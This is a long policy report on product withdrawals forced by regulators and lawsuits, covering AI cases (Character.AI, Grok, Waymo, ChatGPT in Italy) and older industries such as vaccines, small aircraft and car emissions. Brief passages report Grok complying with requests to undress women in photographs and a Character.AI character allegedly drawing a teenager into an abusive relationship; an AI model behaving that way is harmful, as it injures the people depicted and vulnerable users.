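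Character.AI let users talk at length with invented characters. IAPP describes the best-known lawsuit against the company, brought by a Florida mother after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a character modelled on one from *Game of Thrones* had drawn him into an emotionally abusive relationship. Other families also sued.

The company first tried redesigning its product. In December 2024 it introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers, and it later gave parents reports on their children's use. The lawsuits continued, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. They could still use characters to make videos and stories. Because adults kept open-ended chat, the company also had to start estimating users' ages.

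No court had ordered Character.AI to do this. Two weeks before the announcement, California had passed a law that allowed minors to keep using companion chatbots if the company took precautions such as reminding them to take breaks and blocking sexual content. Character.AI gave up more than the law required. A lawsuit can have this effect because plaintiffs describe the harm and leave the defendant to find a remedy, and no precautions are guaranteed to satisfy a jury. Public criticism may have mattered just as much.

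Shavell distinguishes between taking care in a harmful activity and doing less of it. The company turned to doing less after taking care had failed to end its legal trouble. Whether that was right depends on how well a safer chatbot for teenagers could have worked, which the lawsuits did not establish.

### Grok and the ban on nudification apps

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. X first limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of pictures, but subscribers could still use the function. Days later, on 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. It also geoblocked the creation of such images in places where they are illegal.

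By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok entirely, and British, Californian and European authorities were asking questions. Both Asian countries later restored access after X promised more safeguards. The technical fix was already available, since other companies' image generators refused such requests. But X applied it unevenly, and journalists found they could still make similar pictures with the separate Grok app after the announcement.

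Under the EU's December 2026 ban, the maker of a general image generator such as Grok can add filters and keep selling it. A nudification app, made only for undressing people, has no lawful version, because an effective filter would remove its only function. Withdrawal is the intended result there and shouldn't be counted as a failure of regulation. It is too early to know how many of these apps have left the EU.

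### Waymo's freeway driving

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state, but kept operating on city streets, as Fortune reported that month.

The authorities could separate freeway driving from the rest of the service because Waymo can choose a car's route. Passengers can still cross the city, but more slowly. Waymo lost only part of its business, so it still has the money to repair the fault and a strong reason to do so. A ban on the whole service would have stopped city rides too, even though the incidents happened on a freeway.

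Waymo extended the pause nationwide, which suggests it thought the problem was in its software and not in anything specific to California. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them, according to Carscoops. The case is too recent to show how long this kind of ban lasts.

### Features that firms pulled without a rule

Firms also withdraw AI features when no law requires it. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, including Black soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google restored the feature for paying users that August, with a new image model. Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025 after one of them attributed a false headline to the BBC, and restored them later that year as an optional feature.

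Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after one day and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week. The EU's duty to label AI content was about to begin, but it would not have required either company to remove anything.

Google's voluntary pause lasted about six months, much longer than ChatGPT's absence from Italy. So firms might have withdrawn some functions even if regulators hadn't stopped them, and without a deadline they might have kept a few offline longer. But firms usually apply a voluntary withdrawal everywhere, so when a function disappears in one state or country and stays available in a neighboring one, the local law is the more likely cause.

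### When functions came back

| Function | What the authority or plaintiffs specified | Was there a workable fix? | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Faults first, then nine measures 12 days later | Yes, mostly notices, forms and an age question | Yes, after 29 days |
| Replika in Italy | Faults first, then six conditions 140 days later | Partly; the age gate was still easy to evade in 2025 | Unclear |
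| DeepSeek's app in Italy | Faults only | Easy for some faults, hard for data storage | Not by December 2025 |
| DeepSeek's chatbot warnings | A fault, for which the firm proposed remedies | Yes for the warnings, only partly for hallucinations | It never left |
| Face filters in Illinois | Written consent | Yes, because the user can consent | Meta planned a return with consent |
| Face-recognising home cameras in Illinois | Written consent | Not for passers-by | Amazon's was absent at its launch in December 2025 |
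| AI therapy apps in Illinois | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | Only by changing the business | Ash left; Earkick stayed under a new description |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | Harms, but no agreed remedy | The firm tried safeguards, then gave up the function | Stories and videos replaced it |
| Grok's undressing of real people | Stop producing the images | Yes, filters | Its removal was the aim |
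| Waymo's freeway rides | Keep off freeways | Incomplete by late November 2026 | Not by mid-November 2026 |

ChatGPT returned the fastest, after the Garante had listed changes that OpenAI could make without changing the model. Clear instructions were not enough to keep products on the market when complying required the cooperation of strangers, as with doorbell cameras, or a different kind of business, as with therapy.

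The list of fixes may not fully explain ChatGPT's return. Regulators can list fixes more easily when simple ones exist, so a list can reflect an easy problem as well as help solve it. OpenAI also had more money than Luka and more to lose from a long absence, with other European regulators watching, while Luka told the Garante that Italians made up a minimal share of its users. DeepSeek's two cases offer the fairest comparison because they involved the same company and country, although the demands in the data protection case were much greater.

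A quick return is also weak evidence that the product had become much safer. OpenAI met its first deadline with an age check that any child could pass by lying, and Luka's check was not much better two years later. In both cases the regulator had required an age gate, whose presence it could easily verify, before it had evidence that the gate would keep children out.

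## Whether withdrawal makes people safer

Once some of a withdrawn product's users have turned to substitutes, the net effect of the withdrawal is

harm avoided − harm from substitutes − benefits lost

If a product was preventing harm, withdrawing it can make people less safe, even if nobody turns to a substitute.

Suppose a health chatbot has a million users in one country. Each year its bad advice injures 100 of them, while its good advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, prevents 20 injuries. The firm then withdraws the chatbot. Some users move to one with weaker safeguards, which prevents no injuries and would injure 300 people a year if all million used it. The rest stop using chatbots.

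| Share who move to the other chatbot | Injuries avoided | Injuries from the other chatbot | Injuries no longer prevented | Net reduction in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 100 | 90 | 20 | −10 |
| 50% | 100 | 150 | 20 | −70 |

Withdrawal starts to do more harm than good when about 27% of users move, rather than a third, because the original chatbot also prevented some injuries.

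People also lose the chatbot's ordinary benefits. If 20% of users move to another chatbot, the withdrawal prevents 20 injuries a year and leaves 800,000 people without a chatbot. If the chatbot was worth €50 a year to each of them, they lose €40 million a year, or €2 million for every injury prevented. That loss may be justified to prevent deaths, but not to prevent minor harms such as upset stomachs.

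A redesign would often do better than keeping the old product or withdrawing it. If the firm could reduce the injuries from 100 to 40 and keep the good advice, withdrawal would be safer only if fewer than 7% of users moved to the other chatbot.

### The case for staying out and the case against

Sébastien Pant, a spokesman for the European consumer group BEUC, said in April 2025 that if companies cannot guarantee that their AI products respect the law, "consumers are not missing out", because those products are not yet safe to release, TechRepublic reported. Pant thinks companies should adapt new features to existing law rather than the reverse.

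There is a good case for this view. People can't inspect a language model for security faults or find out what it does with their data, so they rely on the law to set a minimum standard, as they do with car brakes. A product's popularity doesn't prove it is safe, since some of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use it. If regulators gave way whenever a firm held back a popular feature, firms would have less reason to redesign their products.

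Pressure from regulators can also end a harmful practice without removing the product. After Ireland's data protection regulator took X to court, the company agreed to stop using certain public posts by EU users to train Grok, and Europeans kept their access to X. The protection may have been narrower than it sounded, though, since the regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

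Critics reply that people still want a product after it is withdrawn. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that laws restricting online services are often ineffective and may lead to more dangerous behaviour. The firms that withdraw are also likely to be the ones that take the law seriously, so their customers move to the firms that ignore it and stay.

Some critics go further and blame the rule for the danger. One, quoted in a Brussels Signal (2026) article on Siri AI, argued that the DMA "mandates the openness while leaving the safeguards behind". This resembles Apple's own security argument, but the critic added that Europeans end up with less choice and a worse product than Americans.

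Pant infers that a product is unsafe because it is unlawful, which is reasonable for a product that leaks personal data but not for one that breaks a competition law. Siri AI is lawfully on sale on Macs in the EU, and its absence from European iPhones doesn't show that it is dangerous. The critics' argument depends on how many people switch to an alternative and how much worse that alternative is. They often assume the answers, but researchers can measure at least how many people switch.

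### Faults that appeared before a late launch

A late launch can protect people if users elsewhere discover a fault first. In December 2024, iPhone users in the UK received an AI summary of BBC news falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The error led Apple to suspend its news summaries the following month. EU iPhone users missed the faulty version because they did not get Apple Intelligence until the end of March 2025.

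Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions at the top of search results, are a similar case. Within days of the US launch in May 2024, some included advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a small rock every day. Google then restricted the use of satire and forum posts as sources. According to TechRepublic, the feature reached the EU nine months after the US and was available in only eight member states by April 2025.

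In both cases the protection was partly luck. Apple had blamed its delay on the DMA, which has nothing to do with whether a summary is accurate. Most of the benefit of waiting also came early. Google launched AI Overviews in the UK in August 2024, three months after the US launch, when it had already made its first corrections, so British users avoided the worst answers without waiting as long as users in the EU.

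Delay also moves the harm to other countries. Europeans avoided these mistakes because British and American users encountered them first, and if every country had waited, nobody would have found the faults. Testing before launch could find some of them without using the public in any country as testers. Neither fault is known to have injured anyone, so these cases are evidence that delay can prevent embarrassment and misinformation, but only weak evidence about physical safety.

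### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 after an order under the GDPR. Italians lost access almost overnight, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used the block to measure what people did without ChatGPT. They studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that records the date of every change.

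Early results suggested a large disruption. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half, or 1.2 percentage points, over the first two working days, then recovered. Their total number of actions on GitHub did not change significantly.

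A larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that one and reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and used four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers, meaning those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block began, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer bugs and other listed tasks.

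ChatGPT may have wasted beginners' time with wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and people reading the answers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Or it may simply have distracted them. Either way, the result is weak evidence of the harm a similar block would do now, because AI models have become far better at writing code.

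Programmers probably also lost less than other users because they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. Google's Bard, which the two economists list as another alternative, did not open to EU users until July 2023.

Many Italians tried to get round the block. According to the earlier paper, which has the more detailed figures, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another place, rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100 on the first working day and were 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. These figures do not show how many people reached ChatGPT this way, since someone can search for a VPN and never install one.

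Kreitmeir and Raschky did not measure whether the block protected anyone's privacy. People who used a VPN could give OpenAI the same information as before. The block also did not help Italians whose details were already in the training data, because ChatGPT could still answer questions about them in other countries. Most of the lasting privacy benefit came from the notices and objection forms that OpenAI added to return to Italy.

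### Where visitors to adult websites went

The best measurements of substitution come from pornography websites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required sites with a substantial amount of pornography to check that visitors are adults. Many sites, including Pornhub, blocked everyone in many of those states instead of checking ages (Ford, 2025, *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*). Other sites ignored the laws and stayed open.

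*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) examined Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws. For each state, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without such a law, to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site had fallen by 51%, searches for a large non-compliant site had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs had risen by 23.6%. The researchers had published their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many different assumptions, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result.

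The 51% and 48.1% are each relative to a different site's starting level, so they do not mean that nearly everyone who left one site moved to the other. Searches are also an imperfect guide to visits. Lang and colleagues found that the two moved closely together between 2020 and 2025, but a person using a VPN would probably seem to be searching from another state. Their figures may therefore exaggerate how many people stopped using the compliant site.

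Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used individuals' browsing records to track the time people spent on each kind of site. The table divides up every 100 hours people spent on leading adult sites before the restrictions.

| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on non-compliant sites that never blocked anyone | 50 |
| Continued on the blocked sites through a VPN | 30 |
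| Moved from blocked sites to non-compliant ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Total use fell by only about 10%. Of the 50 hours on sites that withdrew, people continued 30 through VPNs, moved 10 elsewhere and gave up 10.

An hour on the same site through a VPN presumably does about as much harm as before, so only the other 20 hours affect whether withdrawal reduces harm. Half of those hours moved to non-compliant sites, so withdrawal increases total harm if those sites are more than twice as harmful per hour as the original.

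VPN use reduces the effect of a withdrawal but does not make a beneficial withdrawal harmful, unless the VPN itself is dangerous, as some free ones may be.

Nobody has established whether the non-compliant sites are that much worse. They don't check ages, but neither did the blocked sites before the laws. The laws are also meant to protect children, and the effect on them could be much larger or smaller than the average for all users. A 12-year-old may be less able than an adult to pay for a VPN, but can easily click on the next search result.

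Some AI products are probably much easier to replace than others. One general chatbot is a close substitute for another, and people can download open-weight models that no firm can withdraw. An assistant built into a phone's operating system is much harder to replace, because a rival app can't get the same access.

### Abuse reports after Facebook stopped scanning

Some withdrawn functions exist to protect people. Many messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material by comparing a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known images. Some also use AI to recognise new images or the messages of adults who are grooming a child. The companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that makes the reports available to police around the world.

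On 21 December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law that protects the confidentiality of communications, began to cover online messaging services. It had no explicit exception for scanning messages for child sexual abuse. Facebook and other companies stopped using their scanning tools in Europe, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Defending the privacy of child sexual abuse victims online*. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo publicly committed to keep using them.

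NCMEC (2022) recorded that reports concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks and by 58% over 18 weeks. The annual number fell from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021, while the worldwide total rose by 35%. If EU reports had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 860,000 more in 2021.

NCMEC acknowledges that many factors can affect these numbers, but the sudden drop and the contrast with the rest of the world make Facebook's withdrawal a likely cause of much of the decline. The law may not explain the whole decline. The EU created a temporary exception that took effect on 2 August 2021, yet NCMEC's *Briefly* notes that the decline continued throughout the year. If reports had fallen by 58% until August and then fully recovered, the year's total would have dropped by only about 34%, not 47%. Companies may have been slow to resume scanning, or something else may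 also have been reducing reports.

The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026, which provided a second test. The European Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission proposed, but could not agree on one with the member states. In March it rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

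This time Facebook's owner, Meta, kept scanning. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would continue. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) says they relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service.

Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned of a drastic fall in reports. In May its president, Holger Münch, spoke of a noticeable decrease, according to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. But Meister found that by late June the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, compared with about 560 in 2024. The BKA told Meister that the numbers often fluctuated and that it could not yet establish a concrete link between them and the end of the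 exception.

| | From December 2020 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the law | Privacy rules extended to messaging services | Temporary exception for scanning lapsed |
| Facebook and its owner | Stopped scanning in Europe | Said they would continue |
| Reports to police | Down 58% across the EU in 18 weeks | Down slightly in Germany by June |
| Legal gap ended | 2 August 2021 | 31 July 2026 |

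The German figures cover one country and less than three months, so they are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the legal gap was much the same both times, and the clearest difference was what Facebook did. How much protection people lose under an uncertain law can therefore depend on whether one large company takes the legal risk. A firm that withdraws a protective function may be obeying the law, or it may be more cautious than its competitors think necessary.

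Lawyers disagree about how much risk there was. Meister describes the ePrivacy Directive as banning the monitoring of messages without users' consent. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse images removed from the web, says scanning is not explicitly prohibited even without the exception. IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* adds that the restored exception lasts only until 3 April 2028, so firms may soon face the same choice again. CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that the new version exempts encrypted messaging services.

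### Apple's encryption in the UK

In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new UK users Advanced Data Protection, an optional security setting that encrypts backups, photos and notes stored in iCloud so that even Apple cannot read them. It told people who already used the setting that they would later have to switch it off. Messages and saved passwords kept their strong encryption.

The law behind this was the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the British government order a company to maintain a way of giving investigators access to data. Such orders are secret, but newspapers reported that the government had served one on Apple covering users worldwide.

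The withdrawal left British users worse off because Apple now holds the keys to their backups, which gives a corrupt employee or a criminal who breaks into its systems more to steal. But the obvious redesign, a hidden way into encrypted data, would have been worse for everyone else, because other governments and criminals might have found it or demanded it. Withdrawal limited the damage to one country. In this case, there may have been no safer redesign that complied with the rule.

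The government wants access because encrypted backups can contain evidence about terrorism and child abuse. There appear to be no public figures on how many accounts attackers have breached, or how many crimes police have solved, because of Apple's decision.

### Protecting users and protecting everyone else

Whether Facebook's and Apple's withdrawals made people safer depends on whether one counts their users or the people those users might harm. When Facebook stopped scanning its users' messages, the messages became more private, but abused children became harder to find. Apple's removal of its encryption setting had the opposite effect, making its users less secure but allowing investigators to obtain more evidence.

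The same conflict arises when a firm withdraws nothing. Facebook began encrypting messages in December 2023, which protects users from hackers and spies but also prevents the company from reading the messages. The number of incidents reported to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, even after NCMEC corrected for a new way of grouping reports, and Facebook accounted for the largest part of the fall. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that encryption was the most likely cause, according to the NZ Herald.

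BEUC's argument is strongest for third parties, such as the couriers whose faces a doorbell camera scans, because they never agreed to the risk. But third parties can also be the most exposed to a bad substitute. Withdrawing an image generator does not protect women in photographs if its users switch to another one that produces fake nude images of them.

### Counting injuries

None of these studies counts people who were hurt. They measure code, searches, browsing time and reports to police, which are easier to record. Abuse reports are the closest of these to a measure of injury, but a report does not show that a child was hurt or rescued. The BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and slightly more than half concerned a possible crime under German law (BKA, 2025).

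Even the share of useful reports is disputed. The Swiss federal police said that just under 10% of about 9,000 reports in a year were relevant to a criminal case. NCMEC's analysts reviewed the images in the 2020 reports to Switzerland and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material. Several reports can also concern the same picture. The IWF is right that a drop in reports does not mean less abuse, but it is also hard to infer from the drop how much more abuse took place.

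Injuries are difficult to study partly because they are rare. In the health chatbot example, with 100 injuries a year, the total would often vary between 80 and 120 by chance. A withdrawal that prevented 20 injuries could easily go unnoticed in a single year's figures, even if doctors correctly identified every injury that a chatbot caused. Over 29 days, the length of Italy's block, researchers would expect only eight injuries even without a block.

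Researchers would have a better chance of measuring the effect on safety if withdrawals were larger and lasted longer. The American age-verification laws took effect on different dates in 25 states, so researchers could compare police or health records for minors in states with and without a block. For AI products, they would also need to know which product the injured person had been using, and hospital and police records seldom include that.

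## What older industries show about liability, deadlines and withdrawal

Some older industries have decades of records showing what happened after firms withdrew. In the United States, makers of childhood vaccines, small aircraft and materials for medical implants stopped selling in the 1980s and 1990s as lawsuits mounted. Congress changed the law each time to keep them in the market or bring them back. Carmakers faced strict pollution limits in the 1970s, but they stayed in the market and redesigned their cars.

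### Childhood vaccines

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). In the 1970s, parents began to blame it for seizures and brain damage. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) records nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Lederle, one of three companies selling the vaccine, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

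The other two companies, Wyeth and Connaught, pulled back in 1984. According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), Wyeth blamed lawsuits and the cost of insurance, while Connaught could not get insurance at a price it would accept. Some of Lederle's batches then failed the company's own quality checks, and in December federal health officials asked doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses. The CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that about a third of 583 physicians surveyed had had difficulty getting the vaccine.

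Neither withdrawal was complete. Wyeth kept making the vaccine, which Lederle sold under its own label. Connaught found insurance and resumed full distribution in April 1985, about ten months after it had stopped taking new orders and more than a year before Congress acted. Lederle stayed in the market and raised its price, which reached $11.40 a dose in 1986.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sent most claims to a compensation programme. Families claim against the government without having to prove that anyone made a mistake. If a listed injury appears within a listed time after vaccination, the government must pay unless it proves another cause. A tax on each dose funds the awards. Families who reject the result can still sue the maker, but not over side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2011 that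 this limit rules out any claim that the maker should have designed a safer vaccine.

Suits against DTP makers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and Lederle cut its price to $5.41, its president testified, according to the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet. Buyers also paid a tax of $4.56 a dose, so the total was only 13% lower than in 1986. The larger change was that Lederle could now predict most of the cost of injuries, because a fixed tax had replaced most jury verdicts.

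The law did not bring back many vaccine makers. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, count 26 licensed vaccine manufacturers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. They studied 241 American vaccine licences and found that products with more competitors were more likely to disappear, while coverage by the compensation programme made no significant difference. They attribute this to the high fixed costs of vaccine plants, which lead firms selling similar vaccines to cut prices until most of them leave. Lawsuits may still have been decisive for DTP, since an average across a century of vaccines could miss an effect on one product.

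The lawsuits probably did not make the pertussis vaccine safer. Japan had used a version with milder side effects since 1981, but American companies could not sell one without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, courts even held makers liable for not offering a safer vaccine that the FDA had never approved. The FDA approved the first of the milder vaccines in the early 1990s, after the 1986 law had removed most of the liability. The approval initially covered only older children, and the milder vaccines replaced the old one over the following decade.

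Redesigning the pertussis vaccine might not have prevented the most feared injury, brain damage. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* explains that many of the children thought to have been injured this way probably had Dravet syndrome, a genetic form of epilepsy. Fever after vaccination probably revealed the condition rather than causing it.

The programme has become slow. Its officials generally have 240 days by law to decide a claim, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) reports that more than 3,400 claims were pending in September 2025. At the current rate of about 1,300 decisions a year, clearing them would take over two and a half years even if nobody filed another.

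### Small aircraft

Aircraft makers could be sued over planes they had sold decades earlier. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that annual sales of general aviation aircraft (those other than airliners and military planes) fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. That was about $1,300 for each plane sold in 1978, and about $215,000 each if the $200 million is spread over the 928 planes sold in 1994.

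Many of these suits were probably weak. Beech, one of the three main makers, reviewed 203 crashes that federal officials had investigated and found none attributed to a defect in design or manufacture. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and its chief executive called liability the sole reason. Cessna still spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits after that, including one about a 47-year-old plane. Stopping production could not remove the liability for planes it had already sold, but it did avoid adding new planes that could bring lawsuits for as long as they flew. Cessna may also have been bargaining, since it promised to resume production if Congress changed the law. Expensive fuel, high interest rates and a large supply of used planes had hurt sales too.

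The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended makers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Replacing a part starts a new 18-year period for that part. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that about 65% of the fleet was already old enough for the limit to apply. Cessna and the other main makers returned to the market within a few years. American output reached about 2,800 aircraft in 2000, three times the 1994 level but less than a sixth of the 1978 level, which suggests that liability was only part of the problem.

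Aviation also has accident figures that AI lacks. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame liability costs for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, which left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards homebuilt planes, which have more accidents and deaths. Withdrawal therefore led people to use more dangerous substitutes, which critics of AI withdrawals fear will happen with AI. But 90% seems too large a fall to blame on liability, given how little of the market came back after 1994. The accident rate also fell by 30% between 1981 and 1994, so the older fleet seems to have slowed an improvement without reversing it.

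The 1994 law made owners more careful. Helland and Tabarrok studied what happened when a plane turned 18 and its owner lost the right to sue the maker. The maker had designed the plane long before, so any sudden change in safety had to come from the people flying and maintaining it. They flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok. The comparison can't show whether makers put less effort into the safety of new planes once they knew their liability would expire.

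### Medical implants

In the implant industry, the firms that withdrew were suppliers of materials to the implant makers. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product began breaking up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each joint. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont won every case that went to trial, but that its defence took ten years and cost over $40 million. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from selling the material.

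DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and so did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, whose silicone had led to similar suits over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. They had little to lose by refusing, because sales of polymers for implants were only 0.005% of their sales to other industries.

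Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. They fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. Patents for the materials themselves did not fall, so the suppliers' withdrawal held back their customers' research but not their own.

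The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 let suppliers get out of lawsuits over implants early if their material was not defective and they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patents recovered within four or five years. The evidence that the law caused the recovery is suggestive, because implant makers had also been finding new materials and promising to cover suppliers' legal costs. The number of patents did not later rise above its old level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost, not just postponed.

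Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but their estimate does not fully account for the harm that faulty devices would have done. Nobody appears to have measured whether patients were safer with fewer new implants.

### When liability encourages innovation

These three industries became famous because lawsuits did them unusual damage, so they are a poor guide to what liability normally does. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low to moderate costs went with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average cost, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%.

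Liability could increase research because a safer design reduces future claims. But once expected claims exceed what a product can earn, a firm saves more money by dropping the product than by making it safer. The study is weaker evidence of causation than the implant study because firms that do a lot of research may also sell newer products that cost more to insure.

More recent work suggests that the damage from lawsuits is often limited to the products involved. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over one category of device, both the companies sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products in that category. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not file fewer patents.

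### Car emissions

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No carmaker could meet those limits when Congress set them. A carmaker could be fined up to $10,000 for selling a car that failed, more than most cars cost. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the law could stop car production.

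The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant one extra year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The EPA refused in 1972, but a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. In 1973 the agency granted the extra year but set temporary limits for 1975. Further extensions followed. In 1977, with carmakers threatening to close their factories rather than build cars they could not legally sell, Congress postponed the deadlines again and permanently relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

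The table gives the main federal limits for new cars, in grams per mile.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original targets | 0.41 by 1975 | 3.4 by 1975 | 0.4 by 1976 |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The hydrocarbon target took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide target six years late, with some exemptions even then. But the temporary limits for 1975 were less than half the 1970 levels for both pollutants. To meet them, carmakers fitted most of their 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. By 1981 a more advanced type was also removing nitrogen oxides.

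Carmakers could not have introduced catalytic converters alone, because lead in petrol ruins the catalyst. The EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, before the new cars arrived. It also set tighter temporary limits in California, so carmakers had to try the technology there on a smaller scale. The law limited emissions without prescribing a device, so Honda could meet the original 1975 limits with a new engine that needed no converter.

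The appeals court in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) noticed a problem with deadlines that firms expect to move. Ford seemed to be ahead of its rivals, but if one of them failed to meet the limits, the EPA would probably relax them for everyone. Ford would then have paid for technology that its competitors did not need. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties put firms that had prepared early in much the same position.

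### What separated redesign from withdrawal

| Case | Was a fix within reach? | Could firms predict the cost? | What was at stake for the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP vaccine | A milder vaccine existed abroad but lacked US approval | Not until the tax replaced most lawsuits | Potential claims of 200 times Lederle's annual sales |
| Small aircraft | Not for most old planes, which makers no longer controlled | No, because liability had no time limit | Over $200 million a year across a shrinking industry |
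| Implant materials | Not by suppliers, who did not design the implants | No, even though DuPont won at trial | A $40 million defence over a few thousand dollars of sales |
| Car emissions | Nearly; catalysts needed development and unleaded petrol | Largely, though the dates kept moving | The whole American car market |

Predictability seems to have mattered a great deal. DuPont won every trial, so a more lenient standard of care would not have helped it much. It needed a quick way out of cases where it had done nothing wrong, and the 1998 law provided one. DTP vaccine makers likewise benefited from the 1986 law, although the vaccine's price including tax fell only slightly.

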